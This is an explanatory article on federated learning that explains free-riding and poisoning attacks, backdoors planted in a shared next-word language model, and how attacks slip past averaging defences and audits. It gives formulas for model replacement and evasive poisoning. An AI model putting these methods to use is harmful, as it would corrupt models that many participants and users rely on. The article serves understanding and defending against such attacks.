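# Free-riding and model poisoning in federated learning, and the cost of auditing every participant

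## What does a federated learning server see, and what can it not check?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy to a coordinating computer, called the server, which averages the copies and sends the result back for another round of training. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method. The Google team had phones in mind, since what people type is excellent training data for a keyboard but includes private information such as their passwords.

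Because the server never receives the data, it also cannot tell whether a client used any. A client can return a made-up model and still receive the shared one, which is free-riding. It can also return a harmful model on purpose, which is poisoning. Checking every client's work before averaging requires extra traffic and computation, and a thorough check sacrifices the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

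### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues called their averaging rule Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, and it is still the usual starting point. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round *t* goes like this:

1. The server picks some clients and broadcasts the current global model, $w_t$, to them. A model here is just a long list of numbers, its parameters.
2. Each client *k* trains its copy. It takes a small batch of its examples, measures how wrong the model is on them, and nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Then it takes the next batch. With $n_k$ examples, batches of size *B* and *E* passes over the data, that makes $E \cdot n_k / B$ training steps.
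3. The client uploads the result, its local model $w_{t+1}^k$, and declares how many examples it used.
4. The server takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The sum runs over the clients in the round, and *n* is the total of their examples. The fraction $n_k/n$ is the client's weight, so a client with twice the data counts twice. Since the weights add up to one, the same rule also reads

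$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the client's update, the difference between what it received and what it sent back. A client that wants to cheat has two things to play with, $\Delta_k$ and $n_k$.

McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on 600 examples each and averaged them parameter by parameter. The average was bad when the models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. The server's broadcast of the latest global model gives clients a common starting point in every round. It also gives every client the model before that client has done any work for it, which helps free-riders.

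In the example federation, 1,000 clients take part in each of 500 rounds. The model has 10 million parameters at four bytes each, so one copy is 40 MB. Each client holds 600 examples and makes five passes over them per round, in batches of 50. Each pass takes 12 training steps, so each client runs 60 steps per round.

These sizes are ordinary for phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by researchers from some two dozen institutions, gives 50 to 5,000 devices a round and 500 to 10,000 rounds as typical. Ten million parameters is at the upper end of the model sizes that *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports training on Google's newest system. The 600 examples, five passes and batches of 50 match one of McMahan and colleagues' experiments.

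### What the server takes on trust

At the end of a round in the example federation, the server holds 1,000 lists of 10 million numbers each and 1,000 declared example counts. It has no record of how any of these numbers were produced. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server holds only the sum of the lists.

Any list of numbers of the right length is a valid upload, whether it came from 60 steps of training or a random number generator. In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, Nakamura (2026) treats the server's inability to directly verify that a client has trained as the basic difficulty of the setting.

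*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), notes that the server has neither access to the clients' training data nor control over it. The survey also lists what a malicious participant controls on its own machine, which is nearly everything: the loss function used to measure error, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the batch size. A client can do all the training it was asked to do, but on mislabelled photos or somebody else's data, and its upload will have the same format as an honest one.

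People forget the example count, but it is the easiest item to falsify. Suppose one client in the example federation declares 60,000 examples when it has 600. Its weight rises from 0.1% to about 9%, without any change to the model it sends. Nakamura gives every client an equal weight for this reason. False counts then have no effect, but a clinic with 200 patients counts as much as a hospital with 200,000. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), which studies federations of consumer devices, still computes each client's weight from its share of the data.

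### Phones and hospitals

How much the server can learn by other means depends on who the clients are. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device federations, which draw on up to ten billion phones or other small devices, from cross-silo federations, which typically join 2 to 100 organisations.

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is an example of cross-device federated learning. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that every production Gboard language model trained on user data uses federated learning with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what the finished model can reveal about any one person. Daly and colleagues give figures for one Japanese model on the older system, where phones did the training. It ran for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed.

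Those rounds had 19.5 million places in total, so a contributing phone took part about 2.3 times on average, which leaves almost no track record. Avent and colleagues add that cross-device systems generally don't use client identifiers, so the server may be unable to recognize a phone that has taken part before. About 5% or more of the phones in a round also drop out for innocent reasons, such as somebody unplugging the charger, so a client that disappears mid-round is not suspicious.

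Google has since put a different design into production, in which phones upload encrypted data and protected hardware on the server side does the training. Google still calls this federated learning, under a broader definition it proposed in 2024. The phones no longer do the training, though they still supply the data.

The Cancer AI Alliance, which links four American cancer centres, is an example of cross-silo federated learning. Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four, describes eight pilot projects, including one to predict which patients with cancer in their bones need early radiation. Each participating centre trains the model on roughly 70% of its de-identified records and returns the weights. A central location merges them and sends the updated model back, and the centres test it on the 30% they held out. Dana-Farber, another member, says the eight projects use data from more than a million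 patients.

Four institutions that know each other by name are much easier to police than eight million phones. They take part round after round, so a history builds up, and they can sign contracts. Nakamura objects that a contract does not show whether the agreed training ran. Cross-silo partners may also be business competitors, and their budgets and priorities change over a long collaboration. An organisation that trained honestly in the first year may stop in the second and keep collecting the model.

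### Why honest updates differ

If all clients drew their examples at random from one common pool, their data would be independent and identically distributed (IID). Their updates would then look alike, apart from some noise, and the server could treat an odd one as suspect. Real clients' data is non-IID, meaning its distribution differs from client to client.

Avent and colleagues classify the ways clients' data can differ. Some clients have different labels from the rest; for example, few people outside Australia photograph kangaroos. Others have the same labels but different-looking examples, such as parked cars covered in snow. The same input can also have different right answers, as when two people continue the same half-typed sentence with different words. Some clients also have far more data than others.

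McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme version. They sorted 60,000 handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients saw only two of the ten digits. With the settings of the example federation (600 examples, five passes, batches of 50), a small image network needed 334 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 29 when the digits were shuffled evenly among the clients.

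Non-IID data does not always slow training much, so a federation can train well even when its clients' updates point in different directions. The same team split Shakespeare's plays by speaking role, a more natural kind of unevenness. The fastest run on that split reached its target in 41 rounds, against 192 for an evenly mixed version. They suspect that the few roles with very many lines helped.

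The main difficulty in checking updates is that honest clients can hold very different data. A client that holds only images of the digits 7 and 9 will send an update that looks nothing like its neighbour's, even though it has done exactly what the server asked. A check that flags this client as a cheat has produced a false positive. Clients with unusual data are the most likely to be wrongly flagged, and a hospital with rare cases may be the most valuable member of the federation.

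### Free-riding and poisoning side by side

A free-rider skips the agreed training and sends a fabricated update to obtain the global model or a reward. A poisoner sends an update that damages the global model or steers its behavior.

| | Free-rider | Poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a good model without spending computation or exposing data | Make the model worse, or make it misbehave on chosen inputs |
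| Knowledge needed | The broadcast model and the ordinary protocol; no training data | For crude attacks, only its own data; for subtle ones, the combining rule and an idea of what honest updates look like |
| Visible trace | As little as possible: an update that tries to look average | An update that pulls the model somewhere, though not always in a way that ordinary accuracy reveals |

The free-rider wants the federation to succeed. Nakamura assumes that free-riders make up fewer than half of the clients, because with a majority the model would probably not improve, leaving them nothing worth taking. A static free-rider never trains, while a dynamic one trains honestly in some rounds and fakes its updates in the rest, so a good early record can help it avoid suspicion later.

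A client can poison a federated model in two ways. In data poisoning, it corrupts its training examples, for instance by swapping labels, and then trains as usual. In model poisoning, it manipulates the local model directly. Raj P V and colleagues also separate untargeted attacks, which reduce overall performance, from targeted ones, which affect only a particular task. A backdoor is a targeted attack that is especially hard to notice because the model behaves normally except on inputs that the attacker chose.

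The two motives overlap more than they appear to in the table. A poisoner who plants a backdoor also wants the model to work well on everything else, because nobody deploys a bad model. The poisoner therefore has the same reason as a free-rider to look average, but still has to change the model enough to plant the backdoor.

### Two kinds of audit

*TrustFed* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) combines two ways of checking a client, and the difference between them matters for the later discussion of cost.

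In a model audit, the auditor examines the submitted local model itself, either by looking at the statistics of its parameters or by running it on test data. Su and colleagues treat this as the option that takes fewer resources but is less accurate. The auditor needs only the client's upload, but can only guess how the client produced it. A free-rider that returns the broadcast model unchanged will score the same on the test data as the current global model, while the honest client with only sevens and nines may well score worse.

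A training audit, which Su and colleagues call a parameter audit, checks whether a client did the training it claims, either by examining records of the training or by running it again. In their version, the client saves the intermediate results of its gradient descent and uploads them with the original training data, and the auditor reproduces the local training. For a client in the example federation, the auditor repeats 60 steps and compares the result with the model the client sent. This exposes a made-up model, but it requires the client to hand over its data, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

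Su and colleagues report that this method catches free-riders and model poisoning with high accuracy. They do not list data poisoning, which a replay cannot detect. If a client swaps its labels and then trains as instructed, the replay reproduces its upload exactly. The auditor would have to read the examples and judge that the labels are wrong.

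## How does a free-rider fake its contribution, and what harm does it do?

A free-rider has to upload a list of numbers of the same length as the global model, which the server has just sent it. The published attacks all start with that model, alter it with little or no training, and send it back as if it were an honest local model. They differ in how closely the alteration resembles a real update.

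### Why a client would skip the training

In *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, Lin, Du and Liu (2019) gave what they believed to be the first account of the attack and named two basic motives. One is a lack of usable data, because the client has no suitable data or worries too much about privacy to use what it has. The other is to save computing time. An honest client in the example federation runs 60 training steps per round, while a free-rider can do just one subtraction per parameter.

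Neither motive leads to much free-riding unless participants get something that outsiders do not. Lin and colleagues assumed that clients would earn money or the right to use the finished model. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, had medical federations in mind, such as joint projects on breast cancer and drug discovery. Data is scarce in these fields, so a model trained on it can be worth a lot of money. Its owner would normally keep the parameters secret and sell answers through an online service that limits the number of queries, but members of a federation receive the parameters every round.

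Competition is another reason to free-ride, because an organisation that trains honestly also improves the model its rivals will use. Nakamura cites interviews by Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) in which people involved in cross-silo federations raised a practical concern about fairness, that a member with little or poor data may gain a good deal from a model that the others mostly trained. The model would also get worse by the least if that member stopped training, so nobody is likely to notice from the results.

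### The fakes, roughly from crude to well disguised

As before, $w_t$ is the global model at the start of round *t*, and $\Delta_k$ is the update of client *k*.

**Returning the model unchanged.** The free-rider sends back $w_t$, so

$$\Delta_k = 0$$

Fraboni and colleagues call this plain free-riding. It takes no computation, and the server can catch it by checking whether the update is zero.

**Random weights.** Lin and colleagues' simplest attack fills the update with random numbers, each drawn evenly from a range around zero:

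$$\Delta_k \sim \text{Uniform}[-R, R]$$

The free-rider has to guess *R*. On a small digit-recognition network, Lin and colleagues found that $R = 10^{-4}$ made the fake update visibly less spread out than honest ones. With $R = 10^{-3}$, its spread was indistinguishable from theirs after about ten rounds. They assume that an attacker who has trained similar models before could guess well. Even with a good guess, the fake update has no particular direction, whereas an honest update moves the model towards lower error on some participant's data.

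**Delta weights.** To get a direction, the free-rider can take the difference between the last two global models and send that:

$$\Delta_k = w_t - w_{t-1}$$

The difference between the last two global models is the average update from the previous round, so the free-rider is resubmitting the other participants' combined work one round late. After the first few rounds, the model changes only slightly from one round to the next, so last round's average is a plausible update for this round.

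A free-rider needs two recent broadcasts to fake an update from the difference between them. A phone that takes part twice in 3,000 rounds would subtract models hundreds of rounds apart, and the result would be far too large. Lin and colleagues saw this effect when clients joined only some rounds at random, with replayed updates much more spread out than honest ones. Free-riders who replay the same difference also send identical updates, which no honest group would do.

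**Delta weights with noise.** Adding random noise to the replay makes each copy different:

$$\Delta_k = w_t - w_{t-1} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise also corrects the length of the update. In *Advanced Free-rider Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Shu and colleagues (2021) explain why a replay without noise is too short when clients have IID data. Honest updates all point in nearly the same direction early in training. Near the end they are almost at right angles to each other, because each update then mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data. Averaging *n* equally long updates at right angles gives a result $\sqrt{n}$ times shorter than each one. That is about 7 times shorter with 50 clients, and about 32 times shorter with the example federation's 1,000.

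Zhu and colleagues proposed two refinements. One rescales the replay by the rate at which the global changes are shrinking:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{\lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert}{\lVert w_{t-1} - w_{t-2} \rVert}\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The double bars stand for the length of the vector. The other refinement adds noise to this, and the free-rider estimates how much to add from how far apart honest updates should be at that stage of training. To make the estimate, the free-rider trains honestly for the first several rounds, so a client with no data cannot use this refinement.

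**Stochastic perturbation.** Fraboni and colleagues start again from the unchanged model and add noise whose size follows a theory of how training behaves:

$$\Delta_k = \varphi_k(t)\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varphi_k^2 = \frac{\lambda}{B}\,\frac{\sigma_k^2}{2r_k}\left(1 - e^{-2\lambda r_k E n_k / B}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\lambda$ the learning rate, *B* the batch size and $E n_k / B$ the number of steps the client claims to have run. The other two quantities depend on the client's data. $\sigma_k$ measures how much the training signal varies from batch to batch, and $r_k$ measures how steeply the error rises around the client's best model. A free-rider without data has neither, so Fraboni and colleagues set the noise in their experiments from the first change in the global model and let it fade over the rounds as $\sigma t^{-\gamma}$. This is close to the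 random-weights attack with a better-chosen size, but the noise still has no preferred direction.

In *Assessing Anonymous and Selfish Free-rider Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Chang and colleagues replaced most of the noise with a prediction. Their free-rider uses Adam, a standard training algorithm, to predict from past changes how the global model will change next.

**Adaptive camouflage.** Some servers request both a client's final model and a record of which parameters changed noticeably at each local training step. A client that invents only its final model has no steps to report, and a record it makes up afterwards looks artificial. Nakamura's free-rider instead builds its fake model through a series of small invented steps based on past global models, and derives the record from those steps. The changes in the record then look as gradual as those from real training, though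 the client never trains.

### Free-riders who sometimes train

Lin and colleagues considered only static free-riders because they reasoned that a client with no data cannot train in any round. A dynamic free-rider must therefore own some data.

In Nakamura's main experiments, every client is honest for the first two rounds, then some fake their updates until training ends. In a 50-round run, such a client skips 96% of the work. The two honest rounds are worth doing because a detector that adds up each client's record over time can still count them in the client's favour later. Nakamura also tried making a different, randomly chosen client the free-rider each round, so that no single client built up a bad history.

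Wang and colleagues distinguish anonymous free-riders, which have no data and little computing power, from selfish ones, which have private data but refuse to use it. Nakamura equates this pair with static and dynamic free-riders, but the two pairs do not quite match, because Wang and colleagues' selfish free-rider has data yet cheats throughout. It trains once on a public dataset to make a convincing first impression and never trains on its own data.

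### Why the model still comes out right

For example, three of ten equally weighted clients might return the global model unchanged. The model has a single parameter, which starts at 0, and the seven honest clients always return 1. After the first round the average is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$. The three free-riders then return 0.7, so the next average is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.91$, and the one after that is 0.973. The parameter still converges to 1, but without free-riders it would have reached 1 in one round.

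| Round | No free-riders | 3 in 10 | 5 in 10 | 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.910 | 0.750 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.973 | 0.875 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.651 |

When nine in ten clients free-ride, it takes 35 rounds to get as close to 1 as three in ten get in three.

Under the averaging rule, if free-riders hold a share *p* of the total weight and send zero updates, the new model is the old one plus $(1-p)$ times the honest clients' average update. Training therefore stops only when that average update is zero, which is the same stopping point as without the free-riders.

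If the three free-riders in the example instead return the model unchanged in round one and replay the last difference in every later round, the parameter goes 0.7, 1.12, 1.16, 1.06, 0.99. It overshoots 1 because the free-riders keep pushing in the direction the model was already going, and then it also settles at 1.

Fraboni and colleagues proved a general version for plain free-riding. Write $w_t$ for the global model with honest clients only and $\tilde{w}_t$ for the one with free-riders added. Then

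$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{w}_t - w_t] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The free-riders do not shift the final model on average, even when they add noise with a mean of zero, as in the stochastic perturbation attack.

Fraboni and colleagues' proof assumes that FedAvg with only honest clients converges on average. It also assumes that each honest client's error is a quadratic function with a single minimum, so local training always moves towards the same point. The proof models the randomness of training as Gaussian noise, of constant size in the main theorems, and treats each parameter separately. The quadratic assumption is the least realistic, since a neural network has many good solutions. Free-riders don't change the set of points where training can stop, but by slowing the early rounds they could still cause it to stop at a different one.

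### Do free-riders make the result less predictable?

Two honest training runs never end in exactly the same place, because clients draw their batches at random. Fraboni and colleagues therefore also derived a variance for the gap between the two models. If *m* of the *n* declared examples belong to free-riders, it tends to

$$\operatorname{Var}[\tilde{w}_t - w_t] \to \frac{\left[\frac{1}{n^2} + \frac{1}{(n-m)^2}\right]\sum_j (n_j \rho_j)^2}{1 - \left(\epsilon + \frac{m}{n}\right)^2}$$

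The sum runs over the honest clients, $\rho_j$ is the size of the random noise in client *j*'s local model, and $\epsilon$ measures how much of the old global model remains after honest training. Fraboni and colleagues claim that this variance strictly increases with *m*, the number of examples that free-riders declare. If so, a free-rider that wants a good model should declare few examples.

Their formula does not fully support this. If honest clients train for so long that nothing of the old model survives, $\epsilon$ is zero. In relative units, the variance is then 2.0 with no free-riders, 1.64 when they declare 30% of the examples, and 5.3 when they declare 90%. The variance falls at first, then rises, and returns to its starting level only when free-riders declare two thirds of the examples.

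There is some reason to doubt the rise as well. In the ten-client example, if the honest average is 1 plus fresh noise each round, with variance $s^2$, the model's variance without free-riders is also $s^2$. With them, its long-run variance *v* must satisfy $v = 0.7^2 s^2 + 0.3^2 v$, which gives about $0.54 s^2$. If free-riders outnumber the same honest clients nine to one, it drops to about $0.05 s^2$. The variance falls because blending each new average with the previous model smooths out the noise. The disagreement probably arises because the proof assumes that one term fades to zero, which it does not do in this example. In their experiments, Fraboni and colleagues also saw smaller spikes in the error curve with free-riders present, and attributed this to the same pull towards the previous model.

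When free-riders add noise to their uploads, that noise enters the average. In the ten-client example, three free-riders sending independent noise would add to the average about 3% of the variance that each one adds to its own upload. If the noise from both honest clients and free-riders shrinks to zero over the rounds, so does the gap between the two models.

### What the experiments found

Fraboni and colleagues tested five honest clients on handwritten digits, on small colour photographs, and on predicting the next character in lines from Shakespeare. They added one, five or 45 free-riders, each declaring as many examples as the average honest client, so the largest group held 90% of the weight. To measure how much results vary without free-riders, they trained the honest clients alone 30 times from different random starting parameters.

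With one free-rider, the model performed about as well as one trained only by honest participants, whether the free-rider returned the model unchanged, added noise or added three times as much noise. With five free-riders, the error fell slightly more slowly but still levelled off within the planned number of rounds. With 45, the error fell so slowly that training could not finish in any reasonable number of rounds.

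Even then, the final accuracy was within the range of the honest-only runs. Fraboni and colleagues point out that honest-only training reached this accuracy early and gained little afterwards, so even a badly delayed run had time to catch up. On a task where accuracy keeps improving until the last round, the same delay would lower final accuracy more.

Zhu and colleagues used a larger federation, with 50 honest clients and 1, 50 or 150 free-riders, on images of digits and clothing. On digits with IID data, the final accuracy was again comparable for every attack. When free-riders made up half or three quarters of the clients, training was significantly slower if they returned the model unchanged, added noise to it or replayed the last difference. With the rescaled replay and its noise-matched version, training was about as fast as with honest clients alone.

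That last result is a little surprising because the rescaled replay differs from the ordinary one only by a factor that should usually be close to one. Zhu and colleagues say the speed agrees with their theory but do not explain why the ordinary replay did so much worse.

Nakamura's accuracy figures cannot settle how much harm free-riders do, because every run with free-riders also had a detector switched on.

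Free-rider groups that make up half or three-quarters of the participants are also larger than a sensible free-rider would want. Nakamura considers the range below half realistic, but in that range the experiments of Fraboni and Zhu cover only a lone free-rider, which did no visible damage.

### Who loses what

Slower training is the best-measured harm, and it makes more work for honest clients. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 clients in the example federation return the model unchanged, and progress slows in proportion to the smaller updates. The work of 500 rounds then takes about 714. Over those rounds, the 700 honest clients run as many training steps as all 1,000 would have run in 500. The server also transfers an extra 8.6 terabytes in each direction. Dividing the average update by 0.7 would cancel the slowdown, but the server's operator doesn't know the share of free-riders.

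The experiments leave out a potentially bigger loss, the data a free-rider would have contributed by training honestly. Fraboni and Zhu both compare a federation of honest clients with the same clients plus some free-riders. Both federations learn from the same data, so the comparison can reveal at most delay and noise. If a free-rider is a hospital that stopped training last year, the fair comparison is with a model that includes the hospital's patients. Without those patients, the global model can converge perfectly on the remaining clients' data and still be worse for everyone.

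Wang and colleagues measured a less direct harm. They attacked a federation whose server scores each client's reputation and removes those with low scores. Their selfish free-riders were so convincing that the server instead removed up to 61.67% of honest clients on handwritten digits and up to 37.78% on colour photographs. The researchers expect this to reduce accuracy, because the removed clients were the ones contributing real training. The defence itself caused this harm, which a server that simply averaged all updates would have avoided.

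The remaining harms are supported only by argument. Fraboni and colleagues warn that a free-rider can obtain valuable intellectual property and can also try model inversion, which means reconstructing information about the training data from the finished model. An honest member could do both too, but free-riding lets an outsider with no data do them. Nobody has measured how much such a leak would harm a real federation.

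Rewards paid to a free-rider are wasted, and the amount wasted depends on the payment scheme. Paying participants by the number of examples they declare would tempt a free-rider to declare many, even though a large declaration slows the training of the model it is waiting for.

Wang and colleagues also worry that unfairness will discourage the clients with the largest and best datasets. This is plausible, because those clients gain least from the shared model and could most easily train alone. However, these experiments don't test it, because none includes an organisation that can decide to leave.

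All five papers simulate their free-riders on public datasets, and none reports a case from a deployed federation. This is weak evidence that free-riding is rare in practice, because undetected free-riders would not be reported.

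## How does a poisoned local model corrupt the shared one?

A free-rider's fake update barely moves the average. A poisoner wants to move it, but averaging dilutes each client's change, which the server in the example federation divides by 1,000. The attacker can compensate by sending a change far larger than any honest one, or by sending modest changes from many clients over many rounds.

### Corrupting the data or the model

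The simplest data poisoning is label flipping. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the attacker relabels every example of class *y* as 9 − *y*, so a 3 becomes a 6. If somebody checks the labels, the attacker can keep them correct and alter the examples so slightly that they still look right. Raj P V and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning and consider it infeasible with non-IID data.

An attacker who poisons only the data still has to produce the update through real training, which limits the damage. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(*x*, *y*), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no training example can produce a slope of 7. A model poisoner can skip the calculation and submit a slope of 7 anyway.

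Model poisoning is stronger per client than data poisoning, but harder to arrange. On a phone, a model poisoner has to break through the operating system's protections and take over the training software, while a data poisoner only needs to control what somebody types or photographs. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison the data on roughly ten times as many phones as it could take over completely.

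### Lower accuracy or a backdoor

In an untargeted attack, the attacker may not want to lower accuracy much. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model that would normally reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. Its operator has never seen it reach 85% and may assume that 80% is the best the data allows. A competitor could benefit from such a loss for a long time. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) introduces an attack that aims for a preset degree of harm, whereas most earlier attacks try to make the model unusable.

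Some backdoors respond to a pattern of pixels that the attacker must add to each image. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) focus mainly on semantic backdoors, which respond to ordinary, unmodified inputs. They describe a car whose vision model reads a particular advertisement as a stop sign. Every car with the model would make this mistake without the attacker having to alter any billboards.

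### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one client can plant a backdoor in a single round if the server takes a plain average. In their method, model replacement, the client scales up its update before sending it to offset the division in the server's averaging.

Suppose ten clients with equal weights train a model with a single parameter. The parameter currently stands at 2, and the attacker wants it at 5. Training has nearly finished, so the nine honest clients all return 2. The attacker needs a value *x* for which

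$$\frac{9 \times 2 + x}{10} = 5$$

and therefore submits 32. After one round, the global parameter is 5.

The same calculation works for a full model. If *X* is the backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to receive, and its weight in the average is $n_k/n$, it submits

$$w_t + \frac{n}{n_k}\,(X - w_t)$$

With ten equally weighted clients, an attacker that wants to move a shared parameter from 2 to 5 must submit 2 + 10 × 3 = 32, assuming the other clients leave it at 2. In the example federation, the attacker has to multiply its change by 1,000. If it also inflates its example count to get about 9% of the weight, it only needs a factor of 11, and the poisoned model is much less conspicuous.

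The formula assumes that the honest updates roughly cancel out. This is a fair approximation late in training, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the attack more effective then.

The server can weaken the attack by limiting how far any client may move the model. If the limit is 1, the server cuts the attacker's change from 30 to 1, and the average moves by 0.1, from 2 to 2.1, instead of by 3. Without such a limit, secure aggregation helps the attacker, because the server receives only the total of 50 and cannot detect that one client sent 32.

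Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. They tried to make the model classify certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. After a single poisoned submission, the model did this almost 100% of the time, and its accuracy on the main task did not suffer. Data poisoning by one client in one round had no such effect. When attackers could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

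The researchers tested the backdoor on only a few original photographs. For each type of car, they held back three and made 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. The results show that the backdoor works on cars much like those in the attacker's training images, but are weaker evidence that it works on cars with racing stripes in general.

### Planting a word in a language model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also attacked a language model with 10 million parameters that predicts the next word. They trained it on Reddit posts, treating each of 83,293 users as a client and picking 100 per round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "search online using" with "Bing".

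With 0.01% of the clients, about eight people, model replacement produced the planted word half the time on average. Data poisoning needed 2.5% of the clients for a similar effect, which is about 2,000 people. (The paper's introduction says 400, which does not match its results section.)

The backdoor fades once the attacker stops, because honest clients keep training the model on their own data. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes this as a drawback when a lone attacker plants a backdoor gradually, but still calls the gradual approach more realistic than model replacement. In the Reddit experiment, backdoors that used common sentences faded fastest, but even a fairly poor backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

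Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the survival of these backdoors to the model's structure. About 94% of its parameters are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words in its dictionary, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If the trigger sentence is rare, few clients correct the numbers the attacker changed.

The same effect can defeat the limit of 1 in the ten-client example. Suppose the attacker adds the permitted 1 in every round. If the honest clients return 2 each time, the parameter settles at about 2.11. But if their data has no bearing on this parameter, they return it unchanged, so it rises by 0.1 per round and reaches 5 after 30 rounds.

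Organisations that fine-tune a large language model together can average their updates in the same way, and the arithmetic of model replacement does not depend on the model's size. It is less clear how long a planted phrase would last, because word embeddings make up a much smaller share of a large language model than of the Reddit model, so the explanation for the long-lived Reddit backdoors may not apply.

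Differentially private training gives Gboard's production language models some protection by limiting how much one participant can influence them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that such training partly mitigated their attack but also made the model less accurate at its main task.

### Staying within the spread of honest updates

Any server that can inspect individual submissions can easily spot a 32 among nine 2s. To avoid detection, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the attacker's model with a penalty for departing from what the server would classify as normal. Later attacks rely more directly on the differences between honest clients.

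*A Little Is Enough* (2019), by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, describes an attack that makes small changes to many parameters. The attacker uses the clients it controls to estimate the average honest update and how much honest updates vary around it. It then submits that average, shifted slightly in every parameter.

Some arithmetic shows why this is hard to notice. Let σ be the standard deviation of the honest updates in each of the example federation's 10 million parameters. A typical honest update then lies at a distance of

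$$\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000}\;\sigma \approx 3{,}162\,\sigma$$

from the average. A fake that differs from the average by half a σ in every parameter is only 1,581σ away. Measured by total distance, the fake looks more typical than the honest updates do.

The fake updates do harm because they all shift the average in the same direction. Honest clients deviate from the average in different directions, so their deviations largely cancel. If 100 of the 1,000 clients send the same fake, they shift the average by 0.05σ in every parameter, compared with about 0.03σ of random scatter from the 900 honest clients. With only ten malicious clients, the shift drops to 0.005σ, well below the scatter, so this kind of attack depends heavily on the number of malicious clients.

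Fang and colleagues (2020) instead choose a harmful direction first, opposite to the average honest update. The attacker then looks for a step in that direction that the server's combining rule will accept, so the attacker has to know the rule. Before *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had published their own attack, which adapts the direction to the dataset and takes the largest step that gets through. In one version, the fake update must be no further from any honest update than the two most different honest updates are from each other.

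These attacks exploit the server's need to accept unusual clients. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues) describes the usual defence as drawing a trusted region around several clients' updates and accepting what falls inside. The paper's attack adapts to the region's boundary. A narrower region would leave the attacker less room, but it would also exclude more honest clients with non-IID data.

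### Pushing the same way in every round

An attack can get past the server in each round and still achieve little over a whole training run. One reason is that the attacker can undo its own changes, which Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. They ran the attack by Fang and colleagues on handwritten digits and calculated the share of parameters that the attacker pushed in opposite directions in consecutive rounds. The share was about 10% for roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model made many errors. In the last 1,500 or so, the share was above 40%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the model recovered as the attacker reversed much of its earlier work.

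After 6,000 rounds, equal pushes in one direction add up to 6,000 times a single push, but if the direction were random each time, they would typically add up to only about 77 times a single push. This is because the total of random pushes grows with the square root of their number.

Before it starts, Xie and colleagues' attack, PoisonedFL, randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, and it keeps those choices for the whole run. A random direction is enough because a model pushed far enough that way ends up about as accurate as guessing.

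The attacker always pushes the global model in the same chosen direction and varies only the size of the push. It estimates what honest updates look like from changes in the global model, then copies their proportions in its fake updates. It also checks whether the model is drifting in the chosen direction. If not, the server is probably filtering out the fake updates, so the attacker makes them smaller. The attacker doesn't need honest clients' data or any knowledge of the defence.

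In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues tested the PoisonedFL attack on five datasets, with plain averaging and with each of eight defences. They added 240 fake clients to 1,200 honest ones, and a random tenth took part in each round. The attack raised the error rate in all 45 combinations, by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of them, the final model was about as bad as guessing or worse.

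These are some of the error rates on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90%:

| How the server combines updates | No attack | Strongest of seven other attacks | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 34.2% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Median of each parameter | 34.5% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
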